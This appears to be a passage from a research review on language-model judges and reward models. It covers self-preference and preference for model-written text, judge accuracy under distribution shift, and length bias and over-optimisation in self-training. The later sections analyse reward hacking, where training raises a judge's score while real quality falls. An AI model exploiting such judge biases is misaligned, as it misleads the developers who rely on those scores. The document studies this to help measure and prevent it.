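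Fang and colleagues scored each model-written summary for overlap with the human-written one by averaging four standard measures of shared words and short phrases. For eight of the nine judges, model-written summaries won more often as overlap fell. Mistral 7B chose the model-written summary in less than a quarter of pairs once the overlap score passed 0.5. The human-written summary rarely won at any level of overlap. When overlap was high, the judges more often chose according to the order in which the summaries appeared.

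We would expect part of this trend from any judge that prefers model-written summaries, even for good reasons, because a judge has little basis for choosing between two nearly identical texts. The high-overlap summaries were also produced differently: ordinary summaries never scored above 0.55 for overlap, so Fang and colleagues had models rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases. The small number of wins for human-written summaries is more informative than the trend. Judges favoured model-written summaries even when a model with 1 billion parameters had written them, which makes superior quality a less obvious explanation.

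Fang and colleagues found that small judges strongly favour model-written summaries, but they collected no human preferences, so their results can't show how much of that preference people would share.

### A retrieval test that found no preference

A language-model judge showed no preference for model-written text in a test of search results. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) used 4,000 pairs of search queries and passages, divided equally among four levels of relevance assigned by human assessors. The passages came from a collection that predates modern AI writing tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote every passage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the relevance of the originals and the rewrites, one at a time.

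The judge did not grade the rewrites higher, and it placed slightly more of them in the lower levels. Balog and colleagues also had the judge score the best possible ordering of the passages for each query, once with the original text and once with the rewrites. Their measure, NDCG, is at most 1 and rises when relevant passages come first. On one set of queries it was 0.868 with rewrites and 0.883 with originals, and on another it was 0.825 with rewrites and 0.818 with originals. Neither difference was significant. For human judgements, they relied on an earlier study in which people found that similar rewriting left relevance unchanged, and did not collect new ratings of the rewrites.

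Several differences could explain why this judge behaved unlike the others:

| Study | What the judge decided | Format | How the model-written text arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurito and colleagues | Which product or paper to choose | Two texts | Written anew from features or a full paper |
| Tutone and colleagues | How good a story is | One text | Written anew from a different prompt |
| Fang and colleagues | Which summary is best | Two texts | Mostly written anew from the article |
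| Balog and colleagues | Whether a passage answers a query | One text | Rewritten from the human text |

Judging one text at a time can't by itself explain the result, because Tutone and colleagues' judge also did this and still favoured model-written stories. The rewriting method probably contributed, because a rewritten passage keeps the facts and often much of the wording of the original, and Fang and colleagues found little preference when overlap was high. The task is another likely cause, since a passage's style has little to do with whether it answers a query. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites a 2025 study by Y.-S. Chen and colleagues in which models favoured their own text when the prompt concerned style, but not when they had to use retrieved passages to answer factual questions. The studies also used different judges, and Balog and colleagues tested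 only one combination of judge and rewriter.

Their judges did favour search results that another language model had put in order, although people had written all the passages. On one set of queries, the best possible ordering scored 0.892 under human assessors' judgements, and an ordering by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements, the same orderings scored 0.864 and 0.947. The two models apparently made similar mistakes about relevance, so a judge can favour a related model's choices without favouring its prose.

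### What people prefer

People's preferences vary with the material and with whether they can recognise the source. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked ten annotators with experience of language models to choose among one human-written text and two model-written ones, or to reject all three. The material included essays and answers to questions in Chinese, news and academic summaries in Russian, and summaries and tweets in Arabic.

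Human-written text won in about half of cases. It did best on the Chinese essays and answers, where annotators could almost always tell which text a person had written. On the summaries and tweets, where the source was harder to recognise, model-written text won at least two-thirds of the time. But two of the three texts were model-written, so a random choice would also pick a model-written text two-thirds of the time. The results are therefore better evidence that people stop preferring human writing when they can't recognise it than that they prefer model-written text.

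Human preferences are harder to use as a standard when annotators can tell which answers people wrote. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour text they know a person wrote, in which case some of the difference between a judge and people comes from human bias. Alternatively, annotators may prefer this text because the concrete details that reveal a human author also make it better. Collecting preferences from readers who can't identify the source avoids the bias.

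In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers with knowledge of machine learning three kinds of abstract: the original, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model had written from the paper. Readers who had to guess the source were right on 35 of 98 abstracts, about the rate expected by chance. Their ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, did not put the three kinds in a consistent order. For trust, the fully model-written abstracts scored 0.51, the originals 0.38 and the edited versions 0.28. For clarity, the model-written abstracts scored 0.81, the originals 0.63 and the edited versions 0.82.

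In Akpinar and colleagues' study, readers who knew the source clearly preferred edited abstracts. The blind ratings don't support the paper's conclusion that readers rate edited abstracts most favourably. A judge usually isn't told the source, so the blind ratings are the fairer comparison.

Researchers did prefer model-edited text in a study of paragraphs from scientific papers. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 researchers to compare 200 paragraphs published before ChatGPT with versions that GPT-3.5 had improved. Two researchers rated each pair. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average preference for the improved version was 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement, 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness, though the trustworthiness result was not significant. Miletić and Falk chose pairs in which the two versions differed most,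 so a typical edit might matter less.

Laurito and colleagues' research assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, but they preferred human-written product descriptions, so no single correction for source preference would suit every task. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every model-written answer might help a judge of product descriptions, but it would make a judge of abstracts worse if the amount were larger than the small difference between the judge's preference and people's.

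### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is narrower than source preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define it as a model rating its own output above text by people or other models when human annotators consider the two equally good. They tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it, by fine-tuning models to recognise their own summaries. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Because training can change other things too, they also fine-tuned models on a range of unrelated properties for comparison.

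The main objection to early tests of whether judges favour their own answers is that those answers may be better. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. On 30 of them only the stronger model is right, and on 10 only the weaker one is. If the stronger model judged those 40 pairs of answers perfectly, it would choose its own answer 75% of the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that early tests could have counted such a judge as biased.

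*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to distinguish justified self-preference from harmful self-preference, in which the judge favours its own wrong answer. Stronger models favoured themselves more, but mostly because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions that the judge answered badly, and it fell when the judge wrote a long chain of reasoning before its verdict.

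Even a judge that picks its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself. In the example, suppose the strong model picks its own answer on 6 of the 10 questions it got wrong. If it would also pick another model's wrong answer on 6 of 10 equally hard questions, authorship makes no difference, and the judge is just bad at those questions. Researchers need that second rate as a baseline. According to Żatuchin's literature review, Roytburg and colleagues built a baseline from each judge's voting pattern, and only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference remained.

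Open-ended answers have no answer key, so researchers need another way to separate self-preference from quality. Żatuchin used the 2025 journal version of Laurito and colleagues' experiment, in which five models each wrote descriptions and each judged all five models' descriptions against human ones. If *y*ᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons in which judge *j* chose model *i*'s text, then

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ.

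μ is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is the appeal of model *i*'s writing to every judge, *b*ⱼ is judge *j*'s general leaning towards model-written text, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remainder. γ measures self-preference and applies only when a model judges its own text. Good writing raises *a*ᵢ for all judges, so it doesn't count as self-preference. If the data include every combination of writer and judge, γ equals the average share when models judge their own text minus the average when they judge others' text.

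For product descriptions, these averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, so γ was 1.3 points. It was −1.0 points for abstracts and 5.4 for film summaries. Overall, γ was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test whether chance could explain the result, Żatuchin recalculated γ for all 120 ways of matching the five judges to the five writers. For the combined data, 17 of the 120 matchings gave a value at least as high as the real one.

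The experiment would very probably have detected a self-preference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. By comparison, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. Most of the preference in these data is therefore a taste for model-written text that the five models share. (The newest of them date from 2024, and Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, a business with an interest in whether models share one taste.)

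Other studies in Żatuchin's review report mixed results. Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality, and found that eight favoured their own answers while nine favoured the other model's. Guey and Bougault (2026) used a program to decide which answers were valid and found no self-preference in four model families, though they couldn't exclude effects below 13 points. Awuni and colleagues (2026) never let a judge score its own output, but still found that judges favoured other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

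### When human-written and model-written answers share a pool

A judge's fixed preference for human-written or model-written answers matters when developers have the judge choose the winner and loser from a pool containing both, for instance when they add a human-written reference answer to the model's own samples. It can't reorder the candidates in Yuan and colleagues' self-training loop, because one model wrote them all, and it doesn't affect SPIN, which uses no judge.

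Suppose a judge scores one human-written answer and four model-written ones of the same average quality. Its scores within each group are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and it then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every model-written answer.

| Bonus | Model-written answer wins a single pair | Human-written answer scores highest of five | Human-written answer scores lowest of five |
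|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 76% | 5% | 49% |

With a bonus of 1, the human-written answer almost never scores highest, and it scores lowest in about half of the pools. Training on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, with a method such as DPO, would then often push the model away from human writing that is as good as its own. In single pairs, the judge would prefer the model-written answer 76% of the time, somewhat less than the 83% of the time that Laurito and colleagues' models chose GPT-4's product descriptions. On a task like relevance grading, where Balog and colleagues found no preference, mixing human and model answers might do no harm.

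Self-preference matters when a pool combines the judge's own answers with those of other models. For instance, developers might add a stronger model's answers to give the weaker model better examples. A judge that favoured its own answers would pick the stronger model's less often than it should. The estimates above suggest this effect is usually small, but it could be larger on questions the judge can't answer correctly.

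Keeping human-written answers out of the pool removes only the fixed part of the bias. Żatuchin's review cites work by Z.-Y. Chen and colleagues (2025) in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. It also cites Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to a language model, whoever wrote it. Similarly, Tutone and colleagues' judge gave less predictable stories lower scores on all 11 qualities. Answers from one model can also differ in predictability, so a judge may still favour the most predictable one when people would choose another.

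## Do judges stay accurate as the models they grade change?

Model-written answers change over time because developers replace old models with better ones and because self-training changes a model with every round. A judge that was accurate on earlier answers may be less accurate on later ones.

The risk of losing accuracy depends on the type of judge. Developers train fine-tuned judges and most reward models on fixed collections of graded answers, which can go out of date. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that grades by following instructions, without being trained on its own collection of graded answers. Most of the evidence concerns fine-tuned judges and reward models.

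### Judges trained on older models' answers

In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from one group of models and tested them on answers from another. They had each model attempt every problem in DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers, 20 times. The smaller or older models, which they call weak generators, got about 25% of attempts right, while the larger or newer strong generators got about 45% right.

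Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect solution from the same generator, just as self-training compares answers from a single model. The judge had to pick the correct solution. The judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B. None graded its own solutions, so self-preference couldn't affect the results.

To produce training data, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o write several evaluations of each pair and sorted these by whether they reached the right verdict. They trained the judges in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a judge to imitate the correct evaluations, DPO uses pairs of one correct and one incorrect evaluation, and the third method combines the two. Each judge learned from about 70,000 examples, either all from weak generators or all from strong ones.

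A judge scored a point only if it picked the correct solution in both presentation orders. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first solution would score zero, so these scores are lower than the agreement figures in other studies. If split verdicts counted as half right, a judge that scores 65% here would agree with the answer key 65% to 82.5% of the time.

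Singh and colleagues define three main measures, shown here for Mistral 24B trained with DPO:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | Weak-trained judge's score on strong generators' answers, minus its score on weak generators' answers | 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20 |
| Refresh advantage | Strong-trained judge's score on strong generators' answers, minus the weak-trained judge's score on them | 69.73 − 65.36 = +4.37 |
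| Backward compatibility | Strong-trained judge's score on weak generators' answers, minus the weak-trained judge's score on them | 66.30 − 68.56 = −2.26 |

The next table gives the scores on problems that were not in the training data. The first three columns of figures describe judges with no training or with training on weak generators' answers, and the last shows how much better a judge trained on strong generators' answers did. (Differences come from the unrounded scores.)

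| Judge | Training | Weak generators' answers | Strong generators' answers | Change | Gain from training on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% | −3.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | −4.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | −5.5 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT and DPO | 58.5% | 55.3% | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% | −4.7 | – |
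| Ministral 8B | SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | −4.0 | +2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | −1.6 | +4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT and DPO | 56.7% | 53.3% | −3.5 | +7.6 |
| Mistral 24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% | −2.7 | – |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Mistral 24B | DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | −3.2 | +4.4 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT and DPO | 71.4% | 65.2% | −6.2 | +5.9 |

All nine fine-tuned judges did worse on the strong generators' answers, by 3.6 points on average. Each test set has about 2,500 pairs, so the difference between one judge's scores on two sets has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The two smallest losses could be due to chance, but the average loss probably isn't. Singh and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models or training methods, and recommend measuring the loss separately for each judge.

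### Are stronger models' answers just harder to judge?

Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on older models' answers don't generalise to newer ones. Their untrained judges suggest a different explanation. These had no outdated training examples, yet they lost almost as much:

| Average over the three models | Weak generators' answers | Strong generators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 31.6% |
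| Trained on weak generators' answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on strong generators' answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Training on weak generators' answers raised the judges' scores by about 19 points on both weak and strong generators' answers, so what the judges learned from older models carried over almost completely to newer ones. The strong generators' answers were harder to judge from the start, and this training left that gap unchanged. Training on strong generators' answers raised scores on those answers by a further 4 points.

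Stronger models may make more convincing mistakes, but the way Singh and colleagues formed pairs could also make the strong generators' set harder. A problem yields a pair only if the generator solves it on some attempts and fails on others. Suppose a weak generator solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a strong one solves it 99% of the time. Over 20 attempts, the weak generator has an 88% chance of producing at least one wrong solution, and the strong one has an 18% chance. If the weak generator solves a hard problem 1% of the time and the strong one 10%, the weak generator has an 18% chance of producing at least one correct solution, and the strong one has an 88% chance. The strong generators' pairs would then come mostly from hard problems.

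Singh and colleagues assume the questions in both sets are equally difficult. If they aren't, some of the loss comes from harder questions, and some of the gain from retraining may come from practice on hard problems instead of familiarity with newer models' answers.

The effect was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, where Singh and colleagues tested only Ministral and Mistral. Judges trained on weak generators' answers lost 0.9 points on average, and untrained judges lost 1.4. Training on strong generators' answers added 2.7 points. Singh and colleagues suggest the effect was smaller because MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge and less on long reasoning.

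### What retraining recovers

Retraining on newer answers helped every judge on DeepScaleR, but the method made a large difference. SFT alone gained 0.3 to 2.0 points, while the two methods that used DPO gained 4.0 to 7.6. (The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral 24B with DPO, but its table of scores shows that gain for Ministral 8B with both methods.)

A retrained judge usually remained usable on older answers. On weak generators' answers, it scored 1.1 points lower on average than a judge trained on such answers, with results ranging from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher. Developers can therefore switch to a retrained judge and still grade older models with little loss in score.

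Singh and colleagues also tried updating an old judge instead of training a new one. They took the three judges trained with DPO on weak generators' answers and gave them about 1,000 more training steps on strong generators' answers, compared with 2,800 for a new judge. The table shows scores on strong generators' answers:

| Judge | Old judge | Updated judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
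| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Updating the judge helped much only for Llama. Ministral gained 0.0 points and Mistral gained 0.7. Singh and colleagues write that updating removes most of the advantage of a new judge for these two models, but the new judges still lead by 4.3 and 3.7 points. The updated judges had less training on the newer answers than the new judges did, so a longer update might do better. The result also depended on a DPO setting that controls how far the judge can move from its starting point. When Singh and colleagues let the judges move further, Llama gained a little more, but Ministral and Mistral ended up worse than before the update.

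Changing the problems lowered the trained judges' scores more than changing the generator did. Singh and colleagues tested these judges on new answers to problems seen in training and on answers to unseen problems. Scores were 4.6 points lower on the unseen problems for judges trained and tested on weak generators' answers, and 5.1 points lower for those trained and tested on strong generators' answers. Untrained judges' average scores on the two sets of problems differed by less than a point, so greater difficulty explains little of this loss. Developers who validate a judge on the problems it was trained on will therefore overestimate how well it does on new ones, even if they collect new answers.

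These scores measure how well judges agree with labels recording whether the final answer was correct, not with human rankings. Models wrote every answer. A judge can get better at recognising correct answers without matching people's preferences more closely, as Norman and colleagues found when they compared JudgeBench with MT-Bench. Singh and colleagues' results are evidence about moving a judge from one model's answers to another's, but not from volunteers' replies to model-written ones.

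### Translated prompts and translated responses

An older test of a reward model does use human preferences. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. The prompt is the text to summarise, and the responses are the summaries. They then used software to translate the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

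| Prompt | Summaries | Agreement with human preference | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered agreement by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by 2.0. LeVine and colleagues conclude that reward models are more sensitive to changes in responses than in prompts.

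The reward model's scores may depend little on the prompt. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words, and found that accuracy fell less than they expected even when the prompt was completely random. A model that scores summaries mostly on how well they read would produce this result. It would look robust to new prompts, but it would also give a high score to a well-written summary of the wrong text.

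Translation is also an imperfect substitute for a new model's answers. A poor translation can damage a good summary or blur the difference between two summaries, so the original human preference may no longer be right. Some of the 6.6-point loss could therefore come from incorrect labels. The experiment covers only one reward model and one task. It shows that a change in responses can affect accuracy a good deal, but not how much a newer model's answers would affect it.

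The last column of the table shows how far the reward model's confidence is from its accuracy. A model that is 80% confident on a group of pairs should be right on 80% of them. With translated summaries, accuracy fell more than confidence did. In the experiment with random words, confidence dropped sharply only when the text was badly scrambled. So a reward model can be most overconfident under a moderate shift, which developers are also least likely to notice.

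LeVine and colleagues tried to detect the shift with a formula that combines the two rewards in a pair, assuming that unfamiliar text gets lower rewards. Given one pair with translated summaries and one in English, the formula identified the translated pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is too weak to flag individual pairs reliably.

### When a reward model learns the wording

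A reward model can also fail when a response is reworded without changing its meaning. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced one cause to how some reward models calculate their scores.

An explicit reward model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers **h**, the language model's internal representation of the text, and multiplies it by a learned list of weights **u**:

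*r* = **u** · **h**.

An implicit reward model has no separate scoring part. Its reward depends on how much more likely the trained language model is to write response *y* to prompt *x* than a reference model, usually the same model before training:

*r* = β ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)),

where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the two models and β is a constant. Any model trained with DPO defines a reward of this kind. Developers can train both types on the same preference pairs to give the preferred response a higher reward.

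Training affects paraphrases of the preferred response differently in explicit and implicit reward models. In an explicit model, training raises the reward of any response whose representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. Representations largely reflect meaning, so the reward of a paraphrase usually rises too. In an implicit model, training makes particular words more likely. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so making "certainly" more likely at the start of an answer must make some alternatives less likely, possibly including "absolutely". The reward of a good paraphrase can therefore fall.

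Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank these perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, explicit models still ranked every pair correctly. Implicit models reversed the preferred order almost every time and were right on only 2% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

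Four fixed responses per side make it unusually easy to learn the wording, and results on ordinary preference data were less extreme. Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as both types of reward model. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat preferences, and RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
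|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out solutions | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results strongly support the explanation. Implicit models were as accurate as explicit ones on held-out solutions, but their accuracy fell to near chance on similar problems with differently worded solutions. The chat results are less clear. Explicit models were more accurate on reworded responses, but their accuracy dropped further, by 8.7 points compared with 4.4 for implicit models. Razin and colleagues argue that even the held-out chat responses differ in wording from the training data, which would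 already have lowered the implicit models' accuracy. GPT-4.1 reworded the responses and may also have made the two in each pair more alike in quality, which would lower any reward model's accuracy.

Among reward models trained on chat, the implicit ones were better at judging mathematics and code, so how well a reward model judges new material depends on more than how much it relies on wording.

The 2% result probably doesn't carry over to the judge in Yuan and colleagues' self-training loop. Although they trained the model with DPO, it judged answers by reading them and writing a score, not by calculating how likely it was to have written them. Razin and colleagues also tested reward models whose reward is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. These models work more like a judge, and they behaved broadly like explicit reward models. A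 fine-tuned judge may still lose some accuracy on unfamiliar wording, as the explicit models did.

### Fixed benchmarks and changing models

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark answers, but the answers it grades during reinforcement learning change as the model in training changes. Two reports found that benchmark scores were a poor guide to the results of this training. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), a reward model with a higher score did not necessarily produce a better model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, found that among the leading reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, the main benchmark at the time, tended to produce worse models.

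Malik and colleagues designed *RewardBench 2* (2025) to track later performance more closely, and compared two uses of a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a fixed model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They found that benchmark accuracy was a strong signal of performance in this use. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, training repeatedly updates the answering model to increase its rewards. They call good accuracy necessary but not sufficient for PPO, because the result also depends on the training setup.

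Part of that setup is whether the reward model and the model in training share a lineage, meaning that developers built them from the same base model. Malik and colleagues advise developers using PPO to keep the lineage the same by applying the highest-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model, rather than downloading that reward model.

A distribution shift could explain this advice, since a reward model from another family may be less suited to the answers it has to grade. But a matching lineage could also help in some other way. PPO also favours answers that the reward model overrates, more than best-of-N sampling with a small number of answers does. Comparing the two uses therefore can't separate the effect of a change in the answers from the effects of optimisation.

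### Prompted judges under the same shift

A prompted judge has no collection of graded answers to go out of date, so the gains from retraining in Singh and colleagues' study don't apply to it. LeVine and colleagues and Razin and colleagues also got their results from trained reward models. A prompted judge can still become less accurate if newer models' answers are harder to tell apart.

Singh and colleagues' untrained judges, which are prompted judges, lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the strong generators' mathematics answers and 1.3 to 1.4 points on MMLU-Pro. These small models did only modestly better than guessing, and their losses are hard to interpret because the scoring rule penalises a judge whenever its verdict changes with the order of the answers. Some of the loss may therefore reflect stronger position bias rather than a poorer ability to recognise the correct solution.

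Norman and colleagues found that the best prompted judges are now far more accurate on JudgeBench than earlier ones. But they tested old and new judges on the same answers, so their result doesn't show whether a single judge stays accurate when newer models write the answers. A 2026 judge may easily catch errors made by older models but much less easily catch those made by a model as capable as itself. In self-training, the judge always grades a model as capable as itself, because the two are the same model.

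The closest comparison that uses human ratings is GPT-4o's drop in agreement with raters on English–German translation in JUDGE-BENCH, but the raters and the rating scale changed along with the translations.

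## How does judge error limit self-training?

How much a model can learn in self-training depends on how much better the judge's chosen answer is than an average one. We can't determine that from the judge's agreement with human rankings alone.

### What one round of selection gains

In the quality-spread model, if the quality spread is *s* and the random judge error is *j*, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *j*²). If the judge picks the highest-scoring of *N* answers, the winning score is on average *m* of these standard deviations above the mean, where *m* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four answers and 1.35 for seven).

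Only part of the winner's lead is real, because the judge tends to pick answers that it happened to overrate. The real share is *s*²/(*s*² + *j*²), which gives

expected gain in quality = *m* · *s*² / √(*s*² + *j*²).

The table uses seven answers:

| Quality spread *s* | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with *j* = 1 | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.70 | 2.42 | 89% |
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.96 | 71% |
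| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 24% |

A narrow spread leaves less to gain, and the judge captures a smaller share of that gain. At *s* = 0.5, this judge gains about as much by choosing among seven answers as a perfect judge would by choosing between two (0.28).

The gain grows slowly as the model writes more answers. Going from seven answers to 100 raises *m* to 2.51, which less than doubles the gain. Averaging eleven scores per answer nearly doubles it, from 0.30 to 0.58, provided the errors are random.

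The two self-rewarding projects also used the lowest-scoring answer as the loser in each training pair, which makes the pairs more reliable. With *s* = 0.5 and *j* = 1, the judge would order about 65% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, but about 82% of pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of seven answers. So a judge with low agreement on random pairs can still produce useful training data.

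The formula optimistically assumes that the model learns to write as well as its winners. Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 answers with a perfect score to ordinary supervised training, and the model did no better than one trained without them (29% wins against 30%). This may be because an answer with a perfect score isn't necessarily better than the model's other answers to the same prompt. Training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers did help.

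Ties also slow training, because the model can't learn a preference from two responses with the same score. When Yuan and colleagues skipped the initial judge training, the model gave most answers a 4 and sometimes ignored the scoring format. Two rounds then produced only 541 and 429 training pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main run, and the model improved much less.

### Random error and bias over several rounds

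Random judge errors mostly cancel over many prompts, so the model still improves, only more slowly. A biased judge favours the same feature on every prompt, so each round of training selects for that feature, and the next round starts from a model that already has more of it.

If the judge also has a feature bias, a bonus with standard deviation *b*, the winner's expected lead in bonus points is

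*m* · *b*² / √(*s*² + *j*² + *b*²).

With *s* = 0.5, *b* = 1 and eleven scores averaged per answer, each round raises quality by 0.29 and the bonus by 1.17, which means the judge selects mostly for the feature.

This does little harm while people are indifferent to the feature. But people who don't mind a somewhat longer answer may dislike one that is three times as long. The last column below assumes that people deduct 0.05 times the square of the total shift in the bonus, and that the judge deducts nothing for it.

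| Round | Rise in the judge's score | Rise in quality if people stay indifferent | Rise in quality if large shifts annoy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 4.38 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 5.84 | 1.17 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 7.30 | 1.46 | −0.25 |

The judge's score rises by the same amount every round, while real quality peaks after the second round and ends below its starting point. These numbers are invented, with the variation among answers held constant across rounds. In practice, training on winners tends to make a model's answers more alike, which reduces *s*. When *s* is already small compared with *j*, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter, so self-training can stall even without any bias.

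### Growing answers

Length is the clearest candidate for a bias that accumulates. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, the average answer from Yuan and colleagues' model grew from 1,092 characters before self-training to 1,552 after one round and 2,552 after two. (They don't state the unit, but AlpacaEval normally counts characters.) The second increase was more than twice the first, but the second round also used 75% more training pairs. Some of the added length may have been useful, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have affected their results.

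*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* introduced a rule to prevent this growth. The winner is the shortest answer in a top tier of scores, from (1 − ρ)*S*ₘₐₓ + ρ*S*ₘᵢₙ to *S*ₘₐₓ, rather than the highest-scoring answer. The loser is the longest answer in a matching bottom tier. If scores range from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4, the winner is the shortest answer scoring at least 4.4, and the loser is the longest answer scoring at most 4.2. Setting ρ to zero switches the rule off.

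With this rule, the average answer grew only from 1,943 characters before the first round to 2,003 after the fourth. To limit growth this much, Wu and colleagues had to raise ρ from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the last. Answers in the last round would otherwise have averaged 2,212 characters. Answers from their baseline without judge training grew just as little, although ρ was zero in its first three rounds. In round 1, a separate filter removed pairs whose winner exceeded 2,500 characters. So self-training doesn't always make answers much longer. This seed model already wrote far longer answers than Yuan and colleagues' model initially did, which may have left less room for growth.

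Varying ρ in the baseline's fourth round also revealed a length bias in GPT-4, which graded the results. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 shortened the average answer from 2,063 to 1,806 characters and lowered the win rate from 36.1% to 32.0%. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both models' answers were equally long, rose slightly, from 34.7% to 35.8%, so most of the apparent loss in quality came from the answers being shorter.

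An outside judge can have the same problem. Wu and colleagues had Starling-RM-34B, a reward model four times the size of their own model, choose the pairs in round 1. The length-controlled win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model judged itself, and they suspect length bias was the cause. Length is easy to measure, but developers would have to know about a subtler bias before they could write a rule against it.

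### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the judge's score but lowers real quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe it as often observed but rarely measured, because measuring it takes so many human labels. They replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

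At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the reward model, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

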